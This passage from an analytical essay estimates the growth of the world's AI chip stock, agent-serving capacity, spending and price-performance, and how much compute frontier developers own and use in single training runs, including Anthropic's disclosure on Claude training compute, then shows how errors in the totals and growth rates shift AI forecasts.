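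Epoch AI words the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to the H100e sold each quarter. The 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold rates therefore measure the same thing over different periods. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, quarterly sales grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A trend that starts in 2022 includes that surge, and one that starts in 2024 leaves it out. (The leading AI supercomputers have also grown 2.5-fold a year, but that rate covers only the largest machines and starts in 2019.)

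The stock can grow at a different rate from sales. If no chips retire, its growth in any year is:

stock growth = 1 + (sales during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

In the invented example below, a stock of 2 units meets one year of sixfold sales growth, followed by steady growth of 2.5-fold.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
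| 0 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 6.0-fold | 8 | 4.0-fold |
| 2 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 23 | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 60.5 | 2.6-fold |
| 4 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 154.3 | 2.5-fold |

In year 1 the stock grows more slowly than sales because it also includes chips bought before the surge. In year 2 sales growth drops to 2.5-fold, but the stock grows 2.9-fold because annual sales are now large compared with the few older chips. By year 4 the two rates are almost equal.

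The world's stock of AI chips has grown in much the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed capacity grew 2.7-fold. In its January table, the stock grew 3.5-fold from mid-2024 to mid-2025, from 3.6 million to 12.6 million H100e, and 2.6-fold over the following year, close to the 2.5-fold growth in sales.

If quarterly sales had grown 2.5-fold a year from the third quarter of 2025, the stock would have grown about 2.8-fold by mid-2026, somewhat more than the recorded growth. Either sales grew a little more slowly than their average since 2024, or later revisions to the database account for the difference.

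A growth rate of 2.6-fold a year is now better than 3.3-fold for updating a recent total. Capacity grew about 9-fold in the two years after mid-2024 (3.5 × 2.6), whereas a rate of 3.3-fold a year implies 11-fold. The gap widens with each further year that growth stays near 2.5-fold.

### One designer or all of them

Nvidia's sales have recently grown about as fast as those of all designers together, so faster growth by its rivals probably does not explain why the Nvidia rate of 2.3-fold is lower than the 3.3-fold rate. In the January table, Nvidia's quarterly sales in H100e grew 2.85-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025, against 2.86-fold for all designers. From the third quarter of 2022 to the same quarter of 2025, Nvidia's sales alone grew 3.2-fold a year.

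More of the gap comes from the difference in periods. The Nvidia trend begins three years earlier, and slower growth before 2022 must have brought its average down to 2.3-fold. The trend also measures a stock, which grows more slowly than sales during a surge.

Missing early data, by contrast, push the 3.3-fold rate up. The table leaves out sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei before the first quarter of 2024, when they make up 25% of the total. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, sales by all listed designers grew 3.6-fold, while sales by Nvidia and Google, which the table covers in both years, grew 2.9-fold.

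Epoch AI expects the effect on its growth rate to be minimal because these companies' share was still small in early 2024. Their share of the cumulative total was small, at 9%, but the trend is based on quarterly sales. A trend fitted to the table's 14 complete quarters gives 3.9-fold growth a year when every designer is included and 3.6-fold with only Nvidia and Google.

Both results are higher than the published 3.3-fold rate. Epoch AI's fit may have included the first quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025, for which the table has only part of the sales. Including those two quarters without adjustment lowers the rate for all designers to 3.4-fold. Missing designers don't affect the rate since 2024, because the data include all five major ones from the start of that period.

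### Measuring capacity by the agents it can serve

All the rates so far except the last two in the table are based on peak arithmetic speed. In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which rates a chip by how many requests from AI agents it can handle at once. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running tests.

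The Russian technology site iXBT describes the modelled workload in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in a cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new ones. The cache stores intermediate results so the model does not have to process earlier text again. Agents work in a similar way. Each step takes in all the previous steps, as SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains, so nearly all the input is old. A request therefore needs a lot of memory but little new arithmetic.

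Epoch AI's earlier inference model allows a rough calculation of how much. For Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, Epoch AI puts the cache at 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens, or about 9.2 gigabytes for 262,000. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The table compares a standard server of eight H200s, the version of the H100 with more memory, with a rack of 72 GB300s.

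| | 8 H200s | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory (gigabytes) | 1,128 | 20,700 |
| Left after one copy of the model | 628 | 20,200 |
| Caches of 262,000 tokens that fit | 68 | about 2,200 |
| Caches per GPU | 8.5 | about 30 |

A GB300 has twice the memory of an H200 but can hold 3.6 times as many caches, because fast connections let all 72 GB300s share one copy of the model. The H200's fastest connections join only eight chips, so each group of eight needs its own copy, which fills almost half of the group's memory.

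Memory speed also matters, because the chip must read a request's whole cache to produce each new token. The GB300 supports 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 does not. For these reasons, one GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200 in Epoch AI's model, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high.

*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also argues for counting memory. Standard performance models assume that either arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a chip. When a chip runs AI agents, both can be underused at once because the memory is full and no more requests fit. The next limit after memory capacity is communication between chips.

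By this index, the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while its peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the peak speed. Google's seventh-generation TPUs supplied another 14% of the agent capacity.

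### How much weight the index can bear

The index describes what the hardware could do, without accounting for how mature a chip's software is or how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI compared the index with a test of Kimi K3, a newer and larger Chinese model, a GB300's measured throughput was about half the modelled figure.

An error of that size affects the level of capacity more than its growth. If every chip reached half its modelled throughput, each year's total would halve, but growth would still be 4.6-fold. If the H200 reached its full modelled throughput and the GB300 only half, the newer chip's advantage would fall from eightfold to fourfold, and growth would be well below 4.6-fold.

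Other measurements suggest the opposite error. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which each GB300 sustained 57.5 agents and each H200 sustained 1.4, a 41-fold difference. Part of that difference may come from how well each system was set up. Artificial Analysis, which runs a benchmark of this kind, cautions that its own staff configured the H200s, not the vendor, so those chips may have more room for improvement.

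Very large models can also change how chips compare. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, more than the 1,128 gigabytes of memory in a server of eight H200s. This probably helps explain why chips of the H200's generation struggled to run it at all in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. The same tests show that the ranking also depends on the response time users expect. For responses that took 40 to 60 seconds, AMD's MI355X, running AMD's own software, beat the GB300 on performance per dollar.

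Even two Blackwell chips can differ by more than their specifications suggest. A GB300 has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of a GB200 and costs about 1.2 times as much, so it should do 1.25 times the work per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured up to 2.31 times as much with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the larger memory allowed a more efficient arrangement of the work. Memory capacity can therefore act as a threshold, which a single conversion factor doesn't capture well.

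The interval of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold, but not the choice of workload, which could matter more. In Epoch AI's May 2026 study, the same GB200s and GB300s could generate 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input but 500 million for requests with 128,000. That study modelled arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and projected growth of about 3.4-fold a year for both kinds of request. The 4.6-fold rate covers a different period and also includes the effects of memory capacity and links, which favour the newest racks.

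Some operators also free up a chip's own memory by moving caches to the server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives and fetching them back when the agent resumes, as SemiAnalysis describes. Where this works well, the older chips are less of a handicap than they appear from a simple count of caches.

Growth in agent capacity is likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so sales were growing more slowly than the stock, as in year 2 of the invented example. The next generation of chips will also probably bring a smaller improvement. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's VR200, part of the Rubin generation, has 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, while a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200.

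The 2.6-fold rate remains more suitable for estimating the hardware available to train large models, because the IPI models a workload with little new arithmetic. The 4.6-fold rate is a better guide to growth in the number of agents the world could run during that one year, though its uncertainty is wider than its interval shows.

### Memory bandwidth

Total memory bandwidth is a simpler indicator of inference capacity. Epoch AI calculates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second from their memory, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 each year.

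Epoch AI reached this estimate by multiplying each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. The main difficulty was that Nvidia's accounts combine the H100 and the H200, which have different memory. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share of the combined total rose along an S-shaped curve, which it fitted to six pieces of evidence, mostly from press reports and company statements. It estimated the share at about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 and 85% by the first quarter of 2025. The interval for growth, 4.0 to 4.5, mainly reflects uncertainty about which version of each chip customers bought, so it is narrower than the true uncertainty.

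Epoch AI's May study compares 4.1-fold growth in memory bandwidth with 3.4-fold growth in computing capacity, but this is probably misleading as evidence that bandwidth is growing faster than arithmetic speed. The 4.1-fold rate appears to describe a running total that starts from zero in 2022, and such a total grows very quickly at first. The 3.4-fold rate is close to the earlier trend in quarterly sales, which is not inflated in this way.

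Counting both as running totals reverses the order, with computing power growing faster than memory bandwidth. Chips sold in 2022 provided about 0.28 million H100e, and the total reached about 21 million by the end of 2025, so computing power grew 4.2-fold a year. Most of the 2022 chips were A100s, which can each read about 2 terabytes per second. That implies total bandwidth grew from roughly 1.7 million terabytes per second at the end of 2022 to 70 million three years later, or 3.4-fold a year.

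The chips' specifications fit this order. Bandwidth per H100e of computing speed fell from about 6.4 terabytes per second on the A100 to 3.35 on the H100, and has changed little since, at about 3.2 on the GB200. The much faster growth in agent capacity must therefore come mainly from larger memories, wider links and shorter number formats.

### Spending and price-performance

Growth in the capacity sold is the product of two factors:

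growth in capacity sold = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. If the total performance of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49).

The split has varied a great deal from year to year. The table uses constant 2025 dollars.

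| | 2024 compared with 2023 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold |
| Performance bought | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

Spending rose from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. It accounted for about 85% of the growth in capacity in 2024, measured in logarithms, but only 43% in 2025. The 2024 figure is somewhat too high because the 2023 data don't include AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Without those designers, spending grew about 2.7-fold in 2024.

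The 3.1-fold growth for 2025 is also higher than Epoch AI's 2.7-fold figure for new capacity in H100e, because the units differ. The price-performance study multiplies a chip's speed by the width of its numbers in bits. A GB300 equals 3.8 H100s by that measure instead of 2.5, because its 4-bit circuits run three times as fast as its 8-bit ones. Performance per dollar in H100e rose about 1.7-fold in 2025, so higher spending accounts for about half of the growth.

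Price-performance improves in spurts. It rose by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to H100s, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending, so little was left to gain from that switch. In the short run, price-performance could stall first, especially if Rubin chips arrive late or cost more than buyers expect. Memory prices add to that risk, having jumped in early 2026 as demand outran supply.

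Over a longer period the rate has been steadier. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it is about 200 times as fast. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement that also averages about 49% a year over nine years.

Average performance per dollar could also rise without any better chips if custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, took a larger share of spending. At the price Google pays its supplier, the v6e TPU provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Sales of TPUs to other companies at market prices would reduce that benefit.

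Spending looks more likely to slow over several years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about 1.6-fold a year. Spending on AI chips grew fivefold from 2023 to 2025, so chips must have taken a growing share of those companies' budgets, or other buyers must have made up more of the spending. Growth that comes from a rising share of the budget cannot continue indefinitely.

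Growth showed no sign of slowing in 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a rise of roughly 76% in the large US cloud companies' capital spending, slightly more than the 70% that the trend in sales requires. This spending includes buildings and other equipment as well as chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing spending by the cloud companies' main customers was growing faster still, 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Much of this money goes to the cloud companies as rent and helps them pay for their investment.

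If spending on chips stopped growing but price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the capacity sold would still rise by about half each year. Growth in the stock would slow more gradually, from a steady 2.5-fold a year to 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second.

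## From the world's stock to the compute in one training run

Twenty million H100e running at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days would perform about 5 × 10^28 operations. No known training run comes close. At the end of 2025, many of those chips were not yet installed, no company owned more than about a quarter of them, and the developers of the largest models used most of their capacity for other work. The size of one run depends on all three of these factors, and some are much less certain than the world total.

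### Chips sold and chips running

The 20 million figure, which is based mainly on chip designers' revenue, counts chips that customers had bought. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 16 million H100e in operation if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and 12 million if they start two quarters after. These figures are the cumulative sales of one and two quarters earlier.

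Because the stock roughly triples each year, even a lag of one month would leave only about 18 million H100e running.

The best evidence on the lag comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. In May 2025 it said installation took about three months from delivery to first income, and by late 2025 it spoke of weeks. The full lag from sale to use is longer, because Nvidia can record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, which still has to build and deliver the server. A lag of only weeks might suggest a total near 18 million. A lag of one quarter is a reasonable middle value, though nobody has measured the average across the industry.

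### Owners and users

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Together they owned about 14 million of the world's 20 million H100e. Google had about 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for the other three.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains large models, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from these companies, while Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories have access to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what five developers use for research, training and serving customers, whoever owns the chips. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

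| Developer | Million H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a rough internal split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Reported power and spending, one large site |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a rough internal split |
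| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its two data centres in Memphis |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's disclosure that it had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. No other frontier developer has disclosed as much. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. The last is equivalent to 0.92 million H100e per gigawatt, which is between the 0.70 million of an H100 fleet and the 1.21 million of a GB200 fleet, consistent with a mixture of the two. The conversion assumes that OpenAI reported the power of its computing equipment alone. If it reported the power of whole facilities, the estimate falls by up to 30%, to about 1.2 million, just below the bottom of the interval.

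Spending provides a separate check. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 per H100 per hour, that pays for an average of 913,000 H100s, and a fleet growing at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million averages about 900,000. The method is too imprecise to expect such a close match, since any price from $1.50 to $3 is plausible. The estimates agree less well for 2024, when OpenAI's estimated spending of $6.8 billion would have paid for about 390,000 H100s, compared with an average of about 210,000 from the power figures.

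OpenAI's total also leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might add 25%, and at most 50%.

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide for a different reason. Outsiders know roughly how many chips the parent companies own but not how they divide them. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and some of the other half goes to work such as recommending videos. If *a* is the share of Google's capacity that runs Gemini in the cloud business, and *b* is the share that goes to internal work unrelated to DeepMind, then:

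DeepMind's share = 50% − b + a

DeepMind has more than half only if *a* is larger than *b*, and Epoch AI guesses that *a* is smaller. The estimate of 1.58 million H100e is 40% of the 4 million that Google probably had running, with an interval of 25% to 64%.

The models that choose posts and advertisements are the main competing use of Meta's AI chips. Third parties thought these models used about half of the chips in mid-2025, before Meta moved resources towards frontier AI and began renting extra capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. There are no public figures for either change.

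Estimates of Anthropic's capacity conflict. In an internal memo, OpenAI put it at 1.4 gigawatts, which is about 1.3 million H100e at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power. But Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's, which suggests 0.7 million. Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which cost less and draw more power for the same speed, so the first figure may be too high and the second too low. One Amazon campus in Indiana accounted for about 500,000 H100e.

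The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. If their errors are independent, the true total is probably between about 5 and 7.5 million. The 6.1 million is 38% of the world's running capacity with a lag of one quarter and 51% with a lag of two. But a longer lag would probably also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which are based on chips the parent companies bought, so the combined share was probably still under half. The rest of the capacity served smaller developers, openly available models, and AI for uses such as recommendations, images, biology and robots.

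These shares can change without any new chips being made, because companies can rent capacity from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from a competitor. That is equal to half of the competitor's total capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its fleet is by now much larger than the one in the table.

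### Serving users, experiments and final runs

A developer divides its chips between inference and research and development (R&D). The final training run, which produces a released model, is only part of R&D. The rest includes smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and training models that the developer never releases.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024. The R&D figure is partly a guess, because OpenAI reportedly booked $1 billion for research computing whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the amount. In 2025, OpenAI split its spending roughly evenly between inference and R&D computing.

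Anthropic seems to have spent a slightly larger share of its cloud bill on R&D. It spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. If its total cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, or about $6.5 billion, training and research made up around 60% of it.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

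| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies disclosed the total but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu took the models that each company released about a quarter after the spending, estimated the operations needed to train them, and converted these to dollars:

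cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach during training. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for most training and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model, the share is about 12%. At the top of the range, Hailuo 02 alone would account for 36% of the R&D budget. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy what has worked elsewhere and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

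The shares also measure spending rather than operations performed. Chips that run experiments are idle more often than those used for final runs, either between jobs or after a failure. If final runs reached 35% of peak speed and all other research reached 15%, OpenAI's final runs would have accounted for 20% of its research operations but 9.6% of the cost, and MiniMax's for about 40% of its operations.

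Final training runs don't necessarily grow with a developer's budget. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's R&D spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by further training an existing kind of model than by doing a larger initial run. A forecast that scaled up GPT-4.5's compute in line with spending would have predicted an increase when compute actually fell.

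### A worked example

The calculation for a single run is:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Take OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and assume that it gives a fifth of them, or 340,000, to one run. The run lasts 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, and the chips reach 35% of their peak 16-bit speed:

340,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 7.78 million ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP

The size of the fleet is the only input estimated with an interval. The others are assumptions, which the table varies one at a time.

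| Change | Operations in the run |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2 × 10^26 |
| Fleet of 1.25 or 2.19 million H100e | 6.7 × 10^26 or 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 5% or 50% of the fleet | 2.3 × 10^26 or 2.3 × 10^27 |
| 15% or 40% utilisation | 3.9 × 10^26 or 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 30 or 165 days | 3.1 × 10^26 or 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, same utilisation | 1.8 × 10^27 |

The 16-bit result ranges from 2.4 × 10^25 with every input at its low value to 6.2 × 10^27 with every input at its high value, a factor of about 250. Even if the errors are independent, the range spans a factor of about 20. Very little of this comes from the fleet estimate, whose interval spans a factor of 1.7, so a perfect count of OpenAI's chips, or of the world's, would leave the result almost as uncertain.

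Most of the uncertainty is in the share of the fleet that one run uses, and the evidence on it is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. Based on its power figures, OpenAI had the equivalent of perhaps 200,000 H100s in the middle of that year, so the run used between a fifth and a half of them.

OpenAI's budget suggests a smaller share. Using a fifth of a fleet for 90 days takes 5% of its chip time for the year. If half the fleet does R&D, that is 10% of R&D compute, about the share OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024. A run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore plausible for a developer that puts nearly a year's compute for final runs into one model, but a developer that releases a new model every couple of months has to divide that compute among them.

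Using the 340,000 H100e together would also be difficult in practice. They would exceed the whole of Colossus 1, so the developer would need nearly all of one of the world's largest campuses, or a way to train across several sites.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Frontier developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so there has been little to test such calculations against. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, provided some evidence on 4 December 2026, when he replied to an OpenAI proposal that developers limit themselves by a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations for initial training and reinforcement learning combined, and that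 outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the article as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less".

One H100 at 35% utilisation performs 2.7 × 10^21 16-bit operations in 90 days, so reaching Kaplan's limit of 10^26 operations in that time would take about 37,000 H100s. That is 3% of the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025. Models released early in 2026 trained on a smaller fleet, but even if it was a third of that size, the share would be below 10%. If a training run used one-fifth of the end-of-2025 fleet for 90 days, it would perform 6.4 × 10^26 operations, more than six times Kaplan's limit.

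Other estimates based on hardware are similar. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic's Mythos used around 10^27 operations, "based on Anthropic's overall compute supply". Kaplan's statement is consistent with that guess, because Mythos may be one of the exceptions to "most".

The fleet and the disclosure are easier to reconcile over a whole year. At 35% utilisation, 1.19 million H100e perform 1.3 × 10^28 operations in a year. If 60% of that goes to R&D and a tenth of the R&D to final runs, as at OpenAI, the final runs use about 8 × 10^26 operations in total. That is enough for eight models at Kaplan's limit, or for one much larger model and several small ones. The hardware was therefore a fair guide to the total, and the mistake was assigning most of it to one model.

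Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, explained in the discussion that backslashN started how he would revise his own. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each began with a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. A common rule of thumb reproduces his numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the part of the model that works on any one token.

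| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Operations, by the rule of thumb | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100s needed | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The number of operations falls by a factor of four but the number of chips only by a factor of two, because an H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic charges and earns for running it. He now thinks he overestimated how busy the chips serving customers are. His new figures are still guesses, and he chose them to fit under the limit, so they don't confirm it. The revision shows how several reasonable assumptions can combine into a fourfold error.

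Kaplan's statement gives a limit for most models but no specific figure for any model. It covers released models, while the charts Kaplan published with it include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The released models also include small, cheap ones, which makes it easier for a claim about "most" models to be true. Nesov interprets the wording as allowing that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. The quoted wording doesn't specify a number format.

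Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, attributed the low figures partly to better algorithms. He said much of the recent progress came from those improvements, not just from more computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data. If he is right, the disclosure is a weaker guide to training runs at OpenAI or Google.

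A model's ability is no more reliable than hardware as a basis for guessing how much computing it took. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on a combined score of test results. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text after initial training, which suggests that its initial run was larger or more efficient. But o3 scored higher, 149 to 137, because of reinforcement learning. Ranking the two by ability would therefore probably give the wrong order for the compute used in their initial training.

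Small runs also make rules based on training compute harder to apply. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. At the worked example's utilisation, the world's 12 to 16 million running H100e could have carried out 320 to 430 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. A run of 10^25 needs about 3,700 H100s for 90 days, which a great many data centres could supply.

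## What missing or wrong totals do to forecasts

Some well-known forecasts don't use the world total, so errors in it don't affect them. In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, projected how much a developer would pay for one training run and how many operations a dollar would buy. Multiplying the two gives the size of the run without a count of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is also based on investment. It projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations will rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030.

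Such forecasts still assume that enough chips will be available. At the late-2025 average price of $13,100 per H100e, a developer spending $1 trillion on chips would need to buy 76 million H100e, more than the roughly 55 million that all customers together will have bought by the end of 2026. Readers can therefore use a world total to identify an impossible spending forecast, even if the forecaster never used one.

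Other forecasts start from the total. AI Impacts divided its 2015 figure for the world's computing capacity by estimates of the human brain's computing speed, to estimate how many extra minds the hardware could run if AI were as efficient as people. With the median brain estimate, 10^18 FLOP/s, it got 200 to 1,500 minds. The most favourable combination of estimates gave 50 million.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it, treats the largest training run as a fraction of the world's computing capacity. Developers can enlarge their runs quickly while that fraction is small, but once it is large they have to wait for more chips.

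The most detailed example is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human researchers during 2027. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected a world stock of 100 million H100e by December 2027 and calculated the scenario's training runs from that total.

### How far an error moves a date

If the stock is S today and grows g-fold each year, it reaches a target X after t years:

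t = ln(X ÷ S) ÷ ln g

If the true stock is k times the estimate and grows g-fold each year, the world reaches a given target ln k ÷ ln g years sooner than forecast, or log2(k) doubling times. This correction is the same for every target, so it shifts every date in the forecast equally. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock doubles about every nine months, so a total that is half the true one makes every date about nine months too late. Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.5 in either direction, shifts the dates by about five months either way.

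The same error in a total shifts a forecast date much further when growth is slow. Naik's lowest figure for the world's full capacity was about seven times the top of AI Impacts' range. At 25% growth a year, the fastest that AI Impacts inferred for the years after 2007, a gap that size would have moved a forecast date by eight and a half years, while at 2.5-fold growth a year it would move one by two years.

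The rule also shows when a better total is not worth the trouble. A more accurate count of chips could do little to narrow an estimate of how many minds the world's hardware could match, because the brain's speed is far more uncertain than the amount of hardware. AI Impacts' range for the world's hardware spanned a factor of 7.5, or about 26 months of growth at today's rate. Estimates of the brain's speed ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, and the gap between the lowest and the median alone equals more than 11 years of growth. The 2 × 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s that existed at the end of 2025 would amount to 20,000 minds at the median brain estimate, almost 700 million at the lowest, and a five-hundredth of one mind at the highest.

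Errors in the growth rate are different because they compound. The table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and shows when the stock would reach three targets.

| Target (H100e) | 3.3-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | May 2027 | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| 400 million | July 2028 | April 2029 | April 2030 |
| 1 billion | April 2029 | April 2030 | August 2031 |

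The first two rates are both published measurements of quarterly sales, and they differ mainly because one includes the surge of 2023. Choosing the wrong one shifts the forecast date by five months for a target of 100 million H100e, nine months for 400 million, and a year for one billion. The nine-month shift at 400 million is as large as that from a twofold error in the starting stock. Correcting a twofold error in the total therefore improves a forecast more than settling the disagreement about growth if the target is below about 20 times the present stock, and less if the target is larger.

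The growth rate could also move outside the range measured in the past. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The choice of metric has the same effect as an error in the growth rate. Epoch AI found that capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. If both rates continued, a tenfold increase would take 18 months by the first measure and 29 by the second. Using peak speed to forecast how many agents the world can run could therefore put the forecast almost a year out, even with an accurate chip count.

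### How the AI 2027 forecast has held up

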